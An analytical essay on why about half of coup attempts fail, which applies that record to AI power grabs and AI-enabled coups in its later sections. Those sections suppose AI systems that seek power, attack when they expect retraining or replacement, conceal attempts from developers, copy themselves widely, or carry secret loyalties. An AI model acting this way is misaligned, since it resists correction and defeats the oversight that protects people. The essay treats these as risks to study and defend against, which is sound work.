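Suppose half of all countries are dangerous, with an 8% yearly chance of a coup attempt, and half are safe, with a 2% chance. Three quarters of the dangerous countries have a guard, compared with one quarter of the safe ones, and guards have no effect on attempts. Guarded countries would still have attempts in 6.5% of years and unguarded ones in 3.5%, so guards would appear to nearly double the risk. The same problem affects the link between purges and attempts, which Gassebner and colleagues found to be robust, since a ruler often purges officers because he already suspects a plot.

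Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster suggest in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer Group Effects* that rulers also take account of what other governments do. If guards spread by imitation alone, their presence would be a poor sign of how much danger a ruler was in, but rulers copy governments with a similar risk or history of coups, so guards would still be most common where the danger is greatest.

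According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin argues that new forces cause coup attempts, but concedes that rulers may instead create new forces because they are already in growing danger of a coup. A new force is therefore a useful warning sign for forecasters, but the rise in attempts that follows is weaker evidence that the force causes them.

For success, the bias could go in either direction. If rulers build guards because they face capable plotters, guarded rulers will lose more often than they otherwise would, and the comparison will understate how much guards help. But creating a rival force can provoke the army, so perhaps only rulers with a firm grip on power manage it. Coups against them would fail more often with or without a guard, and the comparison would overstate how much guards help. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) explores how dictators get away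 with creating rival forces and how failed coups affect later counterbalancing. If rulers build guards after surviving a coup, the next plotters will face both a guard and an officer corps that remembers the last failure. Singh found that past outcomes predict later ones, so some of the effect attributed to guards may come from that memory.

De Bruin partly answers this by checking whether the military's strength could explain her results. It was only weakly correlated with both coup success and counterbalancing, so it probably doesn't explain the link between them, although a ruler's general hold on power is harder to measure. Her case studies help more because they show whether the guards resisted the plotters, but they can't show how those coups would have ended without the guards.

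There is stronger evidence that guards make coups fail than that they prevent or provoke attempts. A forecaster who learns that a ruler has a loyal guard outside the army's command should put the plotters' chance of success somewhat below half, unless the guard's commander is part of the plot.

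## The view that the figure reflects when plotters choose to act

If a forecaster can see that a ruler has a loyal guard, so can the plotters, and they may wait until the guard is away or give up. Coup datasets therefore contain only the attempts that somebody judged worth launching, a distortion called a selection effect.

A mountaineer who sets out only when the weather gives her an even chance of reaching the summit will succeed about half the time on both easy and hard mountains, but she will attempt the hard ones less often. Her success rate depends on how much risk she accepts and hardly at all on how difficult the mountains are. If plotters behave like her, a success rate near one half is weak evidence of how well states defend themselves.

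### The break-even chance

The formula that Gassebner and colleagues use for a plotter's expected gain also gives the lowest chance of success at which he should act. Let *C* now be a positive cost, and suppose that doing nothing would leave him as he is. A coup with a chance *p* of success and a gain of *B* is then worth launching on average when

*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C* ≥ 0

which rearranges to

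*p* ≥ *C* / (*B* + *C*).

A plotter who would lose as much from failure as he would gain from success acts once his chance of success reaches 50%. If he would lose three times as much as he would gain, he waits until it reaches 75%. If he would lose half as much as he would gain, he acts at 33%.

The formula can also be used to infer *C* / *B* from the success rate. If every plotter acted exactly at the threshold, a success rate of *r* would mean that *C* / *B* equals *r* / (1 − *r*). The Powell–Thyne rate of 49.7% would give a ratio of 0.99, and rates from 40% to 55% would give ratios from about 0.7 to 1.2.

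Nobody has measured *B* or *C*. Zhu's *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* treats them as roughly equal because both are very large and hard to measure. Ghana in 1979 shows how large they can be. Jerry Rawlings narrowly escaped execution for a failed coup attempt when mutinous soldiers freed him. Weeks after that attempt, he overthrew the government, and the new rulers executed eight people, including three former heads of state. But *B* and *C* can both be very large without being equal. An officer who values his life far above the presidency would need much better than even odds, so the formula explains a success rate near one half only if there is a separate reason to think *B* and *C* are similar.

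### Slow changes and sudden openings

The threshold is the lowest chance of success at which plotters act, while the success rate is an average over all their attempts. The gap between the two depends on how opportunities arise.

Suppose first that the chance of success changes slowly, as units rotate through the capital and allies gain or lose confidence, and that the plotters act when it first reaches 50%. About half of attempts then succeed. Suppose also that the chance rises or falls by one percentage point each week, with equal probability, and that the plotters disband if it reaches zero. A plot that starts at 20% has a 20/50, or 40%, chance of reaching 50% before zero. If the ruler strengthens his defences so that plots start at 10%, only 20% of them reach 50%. He then faces half as many attempts, but the share that succeed is still about 50%.

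Suppose instead that openings come suddenly, such as when a president travels abroad, and disappear if nobody uses them. Each opening's chance of success is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100%. Plotters who act only when the chance is at least 50% use half of the openings, and their attempts succeed 75% of the time on average. If stronger defences shrink that range to 0 to 60%, the plotters use only one opening in six, and their attempts succeed 55% of the time on average.

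| How chances arise | Defences | Plots or openings that lead to an attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow change | Weaker | 40% | 50% |
| Slow change | Stronger | 20% | 50% |
| Sudden openings | Weaker | 50% | 75% |
| Sudden openings | Stronger | 17% | 55% |

The success rate is independent of the defences only in the slow case. If openings come suddenly and their chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a success rate of 50% would mean that plotters had acted on every opening, however poor.

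Some research suggests that changing conditions affect when coups happen. In LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, master's students report that across 150 countries and four decades, rapid political and economic shifts predicted coups more reliably than long-run levels alone. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014), a forecasting study, describes earlier work by Belkin and Schofer that separates a state's underlying vulnerability from the triggers that determine when a coup occurs. Both fit the idea that plotters wait for favorable conditions. But a sudden economic decline could also give soldiers a new grievance without improving their odds of success.

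The slow case has its own difficulty, because a plotter who acts exactly at the break-even chance gains nothing on average. Suppose *B* and *C* are both 1, and the chance of success is 50% today and equally likely to be 60% or 40% next month. Acting today is worth zero. If he waits, he can act at 60%, which is worth 0.2, or drop the plan at 40%, which is worth zero, so waiting is worth 0.1 on average. A patient plotter should therefore wait for a chance that is better than break-even.

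The risk of discovery makes waiting less attractive. If arrest would be as bad for him as a failed coup, waiting is worse than acting today once the chance of arrest during the month exceeds about 9%. Nobody knows the monthly risk, but the Cline Center lists about one conspiracy for every three open attempts, so plotters have reason to hurry. Plotters who felt safe could wait and succeed more often, while those who feared informers would act closer to the break-even chance of success, so a secret police force could lower the success rate without making the palace any harder to take.

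### Capozza's argument

Capozza defends a strong version of this view in *When Coups Win*, arguing that the coups people attempt are not a random sample of possible coups. A small core of plotters moves as soon as its chances of success justify the risk of hanging. On this view, the success rate measures how plotters balance risk and reward rather than anything about the regimes they attack. Capozza argues that this explains why the rate is near one half, why it has barely changed while attempts have become much rarer, and why it is highest for the actors with the least firepower.

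In the underlying model, a coup is a coordination problem within the elite. Each participant's contribution depends on their arms, command and closeness to the centre of power, and people with none of these add nothing. A crowd therefore differs from a coup in kind, not only in strength. The model could explain how an official without troops can matter, since a minister who can give orders inside the palace may contribute more than a battalion in a distant province.

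In Capozza's model, terror can protect a ruler, but it damages the state. In the extreme case, coups stop because the state has become worthless. The break-even formula gives the same result, because the threshold approaches 100% as *B* falls to zero. Capozza also distinguishes terror aimed at particular people, which protects regimes, from indiscriminate terror, which topples them. One likely reason indiscriminate terror has this effect is that an officer who may be punished whatever he does has less to lose by joining a coup.

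The claim about firepower is only partly right. Senior officers do succeed more often than the colonels and majors who command the fighting units, but they also succeed more often than civilians, who have no troops.

The best evidence for Capozza's argument is that the success rate has stayed fairly steady while attempts have declined. But the samples are small enough that a large change in the rate could go undetected, and a steady rate also fits the simpler explanation that fewer people wanted to attempt a coup while the odds of success stayed the same.

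A fall in attempts can help to tell these explanations apart. If plotters track a chance of success that changes slowly, and rulers improve their defences, attempts should become rarer while the success rate stays the same. If instead the prize shrinks, for example because foreign governments cut off aid to juntas, plotters should demand better odds, so attempts should become rarer and more successful.

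### Modelling attempts and outcomes together

Zhu starts by comparing military regimes, which account for 5.6% of country-years since 1950 but more than 22% of coups, with dominant-party regimes, which account for 22.6% of country-years but only 16.7% of coups. Military regimes faced about five times as many attempts per year as dominant-party regimes, yet the success rate is close to half across regime types. This is roughly what we would expect if plotters everywhere waited for similar odds. But these shares imply only about 110 attempts against military regimes and 80 against dominant-party regimes, so a ten-point difference in success rates could easily go unnoticed.

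To allow for selection, Zhu estimates two linked equations. The first relates the chance of an attempt to the type of regime, the economy, political violence and the number of previous coups. The second relates the chance of success to most of the same factors, using only actual attempts. Zhu also estimates the correlation between the unexplained parts of the two equations. If plotters respond to advantages that researchers can't see, such as a disloyal palace guard, this correlation should be positive, because those advantages should make both an attempt and its success more likely.

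The estimated correlation was positive and large, at 0.71, but very uncertain (p = 0.445). If there were no real correlation, chance would produce one at least this large in nearly half of samples. Military and personalist regimes had significantly more attempts than dominant-party regimes, while most factors had no significant link with success. Zhu takes this contrast as evidence that plotters act only when they expect to win. The contrast could also come from the difference in sample size, since the analysis of attempts uses thousands of country-years, while the analysis of success uses fewer than 500 attempts.

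To separate the two equations, the model also relies on the doubtful assumption that the number of previous coups affects whether soldiers make an attempt but not whether they succeed. Singh found that the outcomes of earlier coups do predict success. The number of previous coups also didn't significantly predict attempts in Zhu's own results, so it does little to separate the equations. Income was the only clear predictor of success, and coups in richer countries succeeded less often. Richer states may be better defended, or plotters may accept worse odds there because they have more to gain.

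Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, take a different approach. They build a coordination game in which each potential participant gets a private and imperfect signal of the regime's strength. A person joins if the coup's chance of success, judged from that signal, is at least

1 / (1 + *b* / *k*)

where *b* is the benefit of joining a successful coup and *k* the cost of joining a failed one. This is the break-even formula again, applied to people deciding whether to join a coup rather than to those deciding whether to start one. The authors fit the model to Cline data on about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. In 839 country-years with a coup attempt, 376 attempts (45%) succeeded.

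In the simplest model with a time trend, attempts became significantly rarer. The coefficients imply that a country's yearly chance of an attempt fell from about 10% in 1950 to under 6% in 2021. Regime strength showed no statistically significant trend, but the central estimate still implies that the success rate fell from roughly 48% to 40%, so the result doesn't establish that the rate stayed constant. With added controls, which halved the sample, regimes did become significantly harder to overthrow. That trend was again not significant in the version of the model that also uses information about the size of each coup.

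These estimates can't show whether plotters wait for good odds, because Baker and colleagues assume that they don't. In their model, an attempt occurs whenever the benefits of a successful coup are positive, even if the regime is too strong to fall. The odds affect only how many people join. A larger prize therefore makes success more likely by drawing in more people. In the threshold model, a larger prize makes success less likely because plotters settle for worse odds. Both effects could operate at once and partly cancel out, which could also produce a stable success rate.

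### Striking before a purge

The break-even formula assumed that a plotter who does nothing loses nothing. An officer who expects the ruler to dismiss, jail or kill him is in a different position. Suppose that if he waits, there is a chance *q* that the ruler will purge him, and that a purge would cost him as much as a failed coup. He should then act when

*p* ≥ (1 − *q*) × *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If *B* equals *C*, an officer who thinks he has a 50% chance of being purged should act even if his coup has only a 25% chance of success. An officer who is certain he will be purged should act if his coup has any chance of success.

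Zhu's example of a coup launched in self-defence is Idi Amin's 1971 coup in Uganda. Amin overthrew President Obote, who was trying to remove him from his military command. Officers under threat are more willing to accept poor odds, but Amin's success shows that their odds aren't always poor.

Broader evidence suggests that purges provoke coups. Bove and Rivera (2015), in *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies*, found that purges of insiders increased the risk of a coup, while elected legislatures, which give members of the ruling coalition a share in power, reduced it. The likely reason purges increase the risk, according to *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, is that removing powerful figures makes the rest of the ruling coalition feel more threatened. A purge also removes people who could have carried out a coup, so it may make the survivors more willing to act but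 less able to succeed.

Rulers also choose when to act. Sudduth argues in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that dictators eliminate their rivals when the elite is temporarily unable to strike back, for example just after a coup. If so, many threatened officers will be unable to organise an attempt, and those who try anyway will often fail.

Coups launched from fear would pull the overall success rate below the threshold at which other plotters act. If such coups made up a fifth of all attempts and succeeded 30% of the time, while the rest succeeded 55% of the time, the overall rate would be 50%. The main coup datasets don't record whether plotters expected a purge, so nobody knows the real proportion.

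### Misjudged odds and unequal stakes

Plotters also misjudge their chances. An officer who overestimates his chances is more likely to act than one who underestimates them, so optimists are overrepresented among those who attempt coups.

Suppose half of all opportunities have a 35% chance of success and half have a 65% chance. Plotters who judge each chance correctly, and act only when it is at least 50%, would take only the better opportunities and succeed 65% of the time. Now suppose they misjudge every chance by 20 percentage points, and are equally likely to guess too high or too low. They would take the half of the 35% opportunities that look like 55% and the half of the 65% opportunities that look like 85%. These two groups are the same size, so the plotters would succeed only 50% of the time.

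A success rate of one half could therefore come from cautious plotters with imperfect information or from well-informed plotters who accept even odds. Venezuela's record of no successes in 13 attempts is hard to explain unless the plotters misjudged their chances, they were willing to act on very low odds, or the attempts were coded wrongly.

The differences between ranks are a problem for the claim that the success rate reflects only the plotters' risk and reward. Elite officers succeed in 76% of their attempts, and combat officers, who are outside the ruling group, in 29%. If both acted exactly at their thresholds, an elite officer would lose about 3.2 times as much by failing as he would gain by succeeding, while a combat officer would lose only 0.4 times as much as he would gain.

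The first ratio is plausible, because a defence minister already has money and influence, so he has less to gain from a coup and more to lose. The second is harder to believe, because a colonel who fails may face a firing squad. Fear of a purge or misplaced confidence might explain why colonels act on such poor odds, but that explanation no longer depends on *B* and *C*. Nobody has measured *B* or *C*, so a theorist can choose values that fit almost any success rate. A match between the theory and the rate is therefore weak evidence for the theory.

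A simpler explanation is that elite officers have real advantages. If plotters always acted the moment their chance of success reached the threshold, these advantages would lead to more attempts but not to a higher success rate. Elite officers succeed more often and also make more attempts for their number. Each country has only a handful of them, but they led 40% of the recorded attempts. This looks more like sudden openings, where better-placed plotters get more opportunities above the threshold and those opportunities are better too.

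### Do defences reduce attempts or success?

Selection and the structural account predict different effects from better defences. If success depends on how the state is guarded and plotters ignore the odds, better defences should make coup attempts fail more often without making them rarer. If plotters instead track their chance of success, and that chance changes slowly, better defences should reduce the number of attempts without raising the failure rate.

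| How plotters behave | Effect of better defences on attempts | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| They act when a slowly changing chance reaches their threshold | Fewer | None |
| They use sudden openings above their threshold | Fewer | Lower |
| They ignore the odds | None | Lower |

De Bruin's findings fit the last row, since counterbalancing was associated with a lower success rate but no fewer attempts. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* points in the same direction. It suggests that plotters are less likely to capture the ruler if he already has a presidential guard outside the army. Capturing him would help them succeed, so such a guard could directly affect how a coup ends after it has begun.

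Other studies fit this view less well. Powell found that counterbalancing and similar measures did reduce attempts. In most of their models, Baker and colleagues assume that coup-proofing (arrangements that protect a ruler against coups) has no effect on attempts. When they dropped this assumption, they could detect no effect, which agrees with De Bruin. But they also found that coups were more likely to succeed where there was more coup-proofing. In a simulation from their full model, a one-standard-deviation increase in coup-proofing raised the number of successes among 398 coups from 173 to about 200. Baker and colleagues suggest that coup-proofing may be a symptom of a ruler's weakness, so this result doesn't show that it helps plotters.

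De Bruin's findings count against the strong claim that the success rate is independent of the regime, but they don't show that plotters ignore the odds. A new guard lowers the army's chance of success, but it also threatens officers with a loss of money and status if they do nothing. Suppose the guard lowers a plotter's chance from 50% to 35%, *B* and *C* are both 1, and waiting would now leave him 0.3 worse off. His threshold is then (1 − 0.3) / 2, which is also 35%. He still weighs the odds and launches the coup, but he is less likely to succeed. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* notes that dictators who split up their armed forces run a significant risk of military retaliation, so this combination of worse odds and a stronger motive is realistic.

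A cleaner test would use defences that don't give officers a new grievance, and would compare those that plotters knew about with those that surprised them. A surprise defence can't deter anyone, so it should affect only whether the coup succeeds. The foreign intervention in Benin in December 2025 may have surprised the plotters, since Ecowas had not carried out its earlier threat against Niger. If plotters weigh their chances, officers in the region should now expect intervention and attempt fewer coups than they otherwise would, and the coups they do attempt should succeed more often than Benin's experience alone would suggest. No study has yet made this comparison, and a few years of African coups would provide too few cases to settle the question.

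The evidence supports a moderate version of the selection view. Plotters probably wait for favourable moments, which helps explain how attempt rates can differ fivefold between types of regime while success rates stay similar. But the outcome also clearly depends on who the plotters are, and probably on the ruler's guards. The figure of one half therefore applies to coups that somebody close to power thought worth the risk. A coup by a colonel chosen at random, on a random day, would probably fail much more often, and the datasets contain few such coups because most colonels know they would be likely to fail.

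## The case for expecting many AI power grabs to fail

An AI power grab is an attempt by AI systems, acting on aims of their own, to take control from humans. Whether such an attempt would succeed is a separate question from whether anyone will build systems that would make one. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2021, separates the two questions. It estimates the risk of catastrophe by 2070 using six premises and gives each a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

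| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring it | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
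| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives about 5%. The record of coups is relevant to the fifth premise, that AI systems already doing great harm in pursuit of power would go on to win.

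Carlsmith estimated a 40% chance that AI systems would end human control if their power-seeking had already caused a trillion dollars of damage. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but still far from humanity losing control, especially if AI improves slowly enough for people to react. However, he thinks a world that had suffered that much damage would have dire prospects, because it would probably have failed to act on earlier warnings.

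The other 60% covers worlds in which AI systems do enormous damage but never permanently disempower humanity. It isn't a failure rate for single attempts, because the premise adds together all the power-seeking in the world, so one success would outweigh any number of failures. The 60% also leaves out attempts that people stop before the damage reaches a trillion dollars. If the first three premises are true, his figures give a 26% chance of disempowerment, a 39% chance of enormous damage without it, and a 35% chance of less damage or none. Attempts therefore fail in at least 39% of these worlds, and in as many as 74% if every world in the last group also has a failed attempt.

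Some of the outcomes in the 60% are grim. For example, people might have to share power with a system they can't remove because it controls powerful weapons.

Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, but he gave no new figure for the fifth premise in the note announcing the change. If that premise alone accounted for the rise, its probability would be at least 78%, leaving 22% or less for attempts that fall short. If the first five premises all rose in the same proportion, the fifth would be about 46%. He had also warned that the original numbers were unstable. His central estimate of the overall risk varied from 1% to 10% depending on his mood, and low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%.

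### An argument from coups

No published work appears to argue from the coup record that AI power grabs would often fail. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes the opposite point, using the Chilean military's overthrow of President Salvador Allende in 1973 as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover. In Chile, a powerful group with its own aims took control quickly and was hard to stop or dislodge. That coup shows such a takeover can happen, but a single success can't show how often it happens, and about half of the coup attempts on the list that includes it failed.

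Only about half of coup attempts remove the ruler for at least a week, even though the plotters start with many advantages. They already work inside the state, usually command armed men, and choose the day. They also know the capital, the ruler's habits and many of the officers whose help they need. An AI system that begins without troops or legal authority should find it harder to take power, unless its other abilities compensate.

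An AI power grab would also have to achieve far more than a coup, which counts as successful if it removes one ruler in one country for seven days. The fifth premise requires almost all of humanity to lose power permanently. The success rate of coups falls if success means a year in office or a new regime, and no coup has had to succeed in every country at once.

How closely an AI system resembles a coup plotter depends on how much authority people have already given it. Coups by officers outside the ruling group fail far more often than coups by elite officers such as defence ministers. A system that answers customers' questions has less authority than a colonel, but one that drafts military orders and manages communications for a general staff may be closer to a defence minister. The case for expecting failure is therefore stronger for the near future than for a world in which governments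 have handed much of their work to AI.

### Why plotters need other people

Coup plotters also depend on people who haven't joined them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which is about people using AI to seize power, notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. In many failed coups, the plotters also had a few battalions, but other forces intervened.

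Fence-sitters might be less willing to help an AI system than a general. A general can offer a colonel a place in the new regime, but an AI system that intends to take power from nearly all humans has little to offer anyone who knows its plan. If the colonel in the earlier calculation expects to be as badly off after an AI victory as on the losing side, his sympathy *s* is −4, and he never joins, however likely the AI system is to win. Like De Bruin's palace guards, he has good reason to resist.

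This works only if people know whom they are helping. Carlsmith writes that an AI system might obtain human labour through payment, promises, persuasion or threats, among other means, and might hide behind shell companies or impersonation. A contractor who installs servers for an ordinary-looking company isn't choosing a side. But secrecy becomes harder as the project grows, because factories, laboratories and large computing centres are difficult to conceal. Carlsmith notes that factories for advanced chips cost billions of dollars.

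Holding power also requires cooperation. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson discusses Ghana, where military rulers needed the rest of society to cooperate for the country to function well. He adds that sufficiently powerful AI might replace the people who refuse. If so, this part of the argument weakens as more work is automated, and an AI system able to run power stations, ports and weapons without human workers would avoid one of the main constraints on past juntas.

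### Premature attempts

Some coups fail because the plotters overestimated their chances. An AI system could make the same mistake, partly because it would have no earlier AI takeovers to learn from. It would have to predict how governments, companies and other AI systems would respond to something none of them had faced before.

The more AI systems there are, the more likely it is that at least one will overestimate its chances and act. Suppose 20 different systems each have a 30% chance of taking power, and each will act only if it believes the chance is at least 60%. If each has a 5% chance of overestimating by that much, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Whichever acts first will probably fail, and its attempt will alert people to the others.

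But the errors might not be independent. Twenty copies of one model would probably reach the same wrong conclusion, so the chance that any of them acts would stay near 5%. Carlsmith thinks copies may also coordinate and share information much better than groups of people do, which would remove one of the usual obstacles to a coup.

A system might also act on poor odds without being mistaken. Officers who expect a purge have less to lose from a failed coup, and an AI system that expects its developers to retrain or replace it is in a similar position. Suppose the system would gain as much from success as it would lose from failure, and it puts its chance of being replaced at 80%. By the earlier formula for a threatened officer, it should act if its chance of success is above 10%. About nine in ten attempts made near that threshold would fail.

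The formula assumes that being purged is as bad for a plotter as a failed coup. This may be realistic for an AI system, since developers might shut it down in either case. But a system that cares about some outcome in the world, and expects its successor to pursue the same outcome, would lose little by being replaced, so it could wait instead of trying to seize power.

Carlsmith expects failed attempts to become less common as AI improves. Weaker systems are more likely to misbehave where people will catch them, and he calls such incidents warning shots. More capable systems can better predict when people would detect and stop them, so they should make fewer attempts that are likely to fail. The same selection effect appears in the coup data. A long run of failures by weak systems could be followed by a quiet period, and people might wrongly conclude that they had fixed the problem.

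He compares this to lying, where developers who punish a system for telling lies may train it to avoid only the lies they can detect. Fewer failed attempts to seize power could likewise reflect better concealment as well as better behaviour, and developers couldn't distinguish the two from the outcomes alone.

### Whether humans could recover

An incumbent can lose the first hours of a coup and still win, as happened in Moscow in 1991 and in Benin in 2025.

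Carlsmith thinks people might contain serious AI failures in a similar way. Humans might regain control even after AI systems had stolen money, seized infrastructure or manipulated large numbers of people. Each incident could then lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements or bans on some kinds of automation. He mentions that high-profile nuclear accidents contributed to large reductions in nuclear power in countries such as the United States, although he suspects the reductions did more harm than good.

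The defenders would probably have AI systems of their own, which could act as a presidential guard. Carlsmith expects future defences to include AI systems that humans have managed to keep on their side, at least in some settings, and he also thinks misaligned systems might compete with one another. But a guard is little use if its commander joins the coup, as Niger's did in 2023. Similarly, if the same training flaw affected every leading AI system, the defenders' systems might have the same aims as the attackers.

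Recovery from a coup also depends on finding the plotters. In Benin, the few who escaped arrest couldn't carry on the coup alone. An AI system caught in a laboratory trying to open a Bitcoin wallet would be about as easy to stop, because its developers could shut it down. One that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be far harder to remove, since any surviving copy might start again. Carlsmith suggests that in an extreme case, people might have to shut down the internet or destroy all existing computers.

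If AI capabilities rose very quickly, people would have less time to learn from small failures before facing large ones. Competition could also keep developers from applying those lessons, because those who paid for safer systems might fall behind those who didn't. The case for recovery is therefore much stronger if AI improves gradually and the first serious attempts come from systems that people can still defeat.

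### How much each coup should count

These arguments give reasons to expect failures, but they don't show how to get a probability from the coup record. To use that record, a forecaster has to decide how much evidence one coup provides about an AI power grab.

Suppose she starts with a 20% chance that an AI power grab would fail, and holds that view as firmly as if she had seen five attempts and one had failed. She then adds the 492 coup attempts in the Powell–Thyne dataset up to October 2023, of which 247 failed. If each coup counts as a fraction *w* of a real AI power grab, her new estimate of the chance of failure is

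(1 + 247*w*) / (5 + 492*w*).

| Weight of one coup | What 492 coups are worth | Estimated chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 492 cases | 50% |
| 1/10 | 49 cases | 47% |
| 1/100 | 4.9 cases | 35% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.5 cases | 23% |
| 0 | None | 20% |

At a weight of one hundredth, the whole dataset counts about as much as her starting view, so the estimate is midway between 20% and 50%. At full weight, the dataset overwhelms her starting view.

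The estimate depends more on the weight than on which coup failure rate is used. Defensible success rates run from about 40% to 55%, so failure rates run from about 45% to 60%. At a weight of one hundredth, replacing the dataset's own rate with either extreme would move the estimate only to 32% or 40%. Changing the weight from a thousandth to a tenth moves it from 23% to 47%.

Forecasters cannot learn from coup data how much weight to give it when predicting whether AI power grabs would succeed. A researcher could test how well coups in Africa predict coups in Asia, because both have happened many times. A similar test for AI power grabs would require a record of such attempts, and a forecaster who had that record would have much less need for coup data.

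Another problem with a fixed weight is that each coup should count for less as the list grows. Suppose historians discovered 492 more coups with the same failure rate. At a weight of one hundredth each, they would raise the estimate from 35% to 40%. But they would only make the failure rate of coups more certain. They would not resolve her main doubt, which is whether AI power grabs resemble coups.

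The coup record is also reassuring only to someone who starts with an estimated chance of failure below the rate at which coups fail. A forecaster who started at 60%, just as firmly, would drop to 55% after adding the coups at a weight of one hundredth each. Carlsmith's original estimates also left a 60% chance that damaging power-seeking would fall short, although his figure covers all attempts together and hers covers one.

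An actual AI power grab would count in full as evidence. A single failed attempt would raise the first forecaster's estimate from 20% to 33%, almost as much as all 492 coups would if each counted as a hundredth of an attempt. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their AI agents took unauthorised actions. The companies contained these incidents, and none appears to have been an attempt to take power, so they can't be used to estimate how often such attempts succeed.

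## The case against carrying the coup rate over to AI

About half of coups fail, because other soldiers refuse to join, guards fight back, or some plotters misjudge their chances or act out of fear. The coup failure rate is a good guide to AI seizures of power only if these causes would still apply, and some of them might not. Which causes apply may also differ between a power grab by an AI and an AI-enabled coup, in which a person or small group relies on AI systems to seize power.

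### Soldiers who don't need persuading

A general who plans a coup needs thousands of people to obey him or at least stay out of his way. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can all refuse orders. In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI could do these people's jobs, so a plotter would no longer need their consent.

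- **Open loyalty to one leader.** In a crisis, a head of state might insist that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The army might then deploy robots trained to follow both the law and his orders, without a clear rule for cases where the two conflict.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company that had replaced its researchers with AI could order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation could pass the loyalty on until one of them designed weapons for the army.
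- **Exclusive access.** A few people might control AI that is far better than anyone else's at weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

All three depend on AI much more capable than anything that existed when the report came out in April 2025.

Davidson told AXRP that secret loyalty from 10% of military AI systems would be enough for a coup if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. In Singh's theory, human fence-sitters stay passive because they can't tell who is winning. AI systems might stay passive because their developers trained them to do nothing when the legal position is unclear. That default would help whoever moved first, even though it sounds cautious.

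AI could also mislead human officers. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of the military relies on the same AI system for strategic advice. The plotters hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that the army already supports the coup. Officers might trust a system they already use more than a stranger on the radio. But an officer who gets the message privately can't be sure that his colleagues have heard it too, as he could with a broadcast.

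The coup record also includes few attempts in established democracies. Forethought attributes this to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions and their expectation that other soldiers will be loyal too. Robots that obey one person would remove that protection, so an AI-enabled coup could happen in countries with almost no history of coups.

An AI power grab would need even less persuasion if the systems running the weapons already shared its aims. Human officers might refuse to help, but their refusal matters only while the weapons can't be used without them.

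### How long it takes to automate an army

Armed forces still need many people. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes eight barriers to military AI, ranging from technical problems to the human approval that commanders require before using force. These barriers also affect how soon coup plotters could do without soldiers, though Steckler wasn't writing about coups.

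The drones used in Ukraine still need at least one human pilot each. The best object-detection models that can run on small onboard computers perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, the captain of an American warship delayed an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat. Even a new fitness test took the US Army twelve years. As long as each drone needs a pilot, a plotter needs the pilots' cooperation, and Singh's theory still applies to them.

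Earlier technologies also spread slowly. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, gives the example of laser-guided bombs, which worked in Vietnam well before armed forces used them widely. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that the complexity and uncertainty of war tend to frustrate ambitious plans for automation.

These are reasons to expect a delay, but it might be short. Steckler thinks a total war with a rival such as China would lower most of the barriers. Software also spreads faster than robots. An American official he cites said computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. Plotters might therefore be able to corrupt an AI adviser long before they could replace infantry with robots.

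Davidson raises another difficulty for company leaders. He told AXRP that a future army might have hundreds of different AI systems controlling hundreds of kinds of equipment. A company would have to keep secret control of enough of these systems while contractors reviewed the designs and the military looked for foreign spies. He thinks this might be impossible. A head of state would have an easier task because he could openly demand that the systems obey him.

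Plotters could avoid the state's army by secretly building their own. Forethought argues that AI could design and manufacture weapons quickly without human workers who could expose the project. But Steckler notes that mass-producing autonomous drones in the United States would require hugely expanding manufacturing and developing substitutes for Chinese parts that currently have none. Plotters would find it hard to hide either effort unless AI had already automated much of the economy.

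### Defenders with AI of their own

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked why other people wouldn't use equally powerful AI to stop a coup. Davidson answered that they might not have it, or might have no way to use it. If the government owns the military robots and decides what software they run, its opponents can't install their own.

He suggests that armies buy AI from at least two companies, so that one company's system could control a robot and the other's could shut it down. This resembles counterbalancing, because a plotter who controlled the first system would still face a force outside his command. Unlike De Bruin's human guards, an AI guard may have no stake in the old regime, so whether it resists would depend on its training and on who can change its instructions.

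A second system helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. Forethought warns that a single company's AI might design most military systems and reuse software across them. A few flaws could then let an attacker into most of the army's systems at once, whereas plotters in an ordinary coup have to win over one commander after another.

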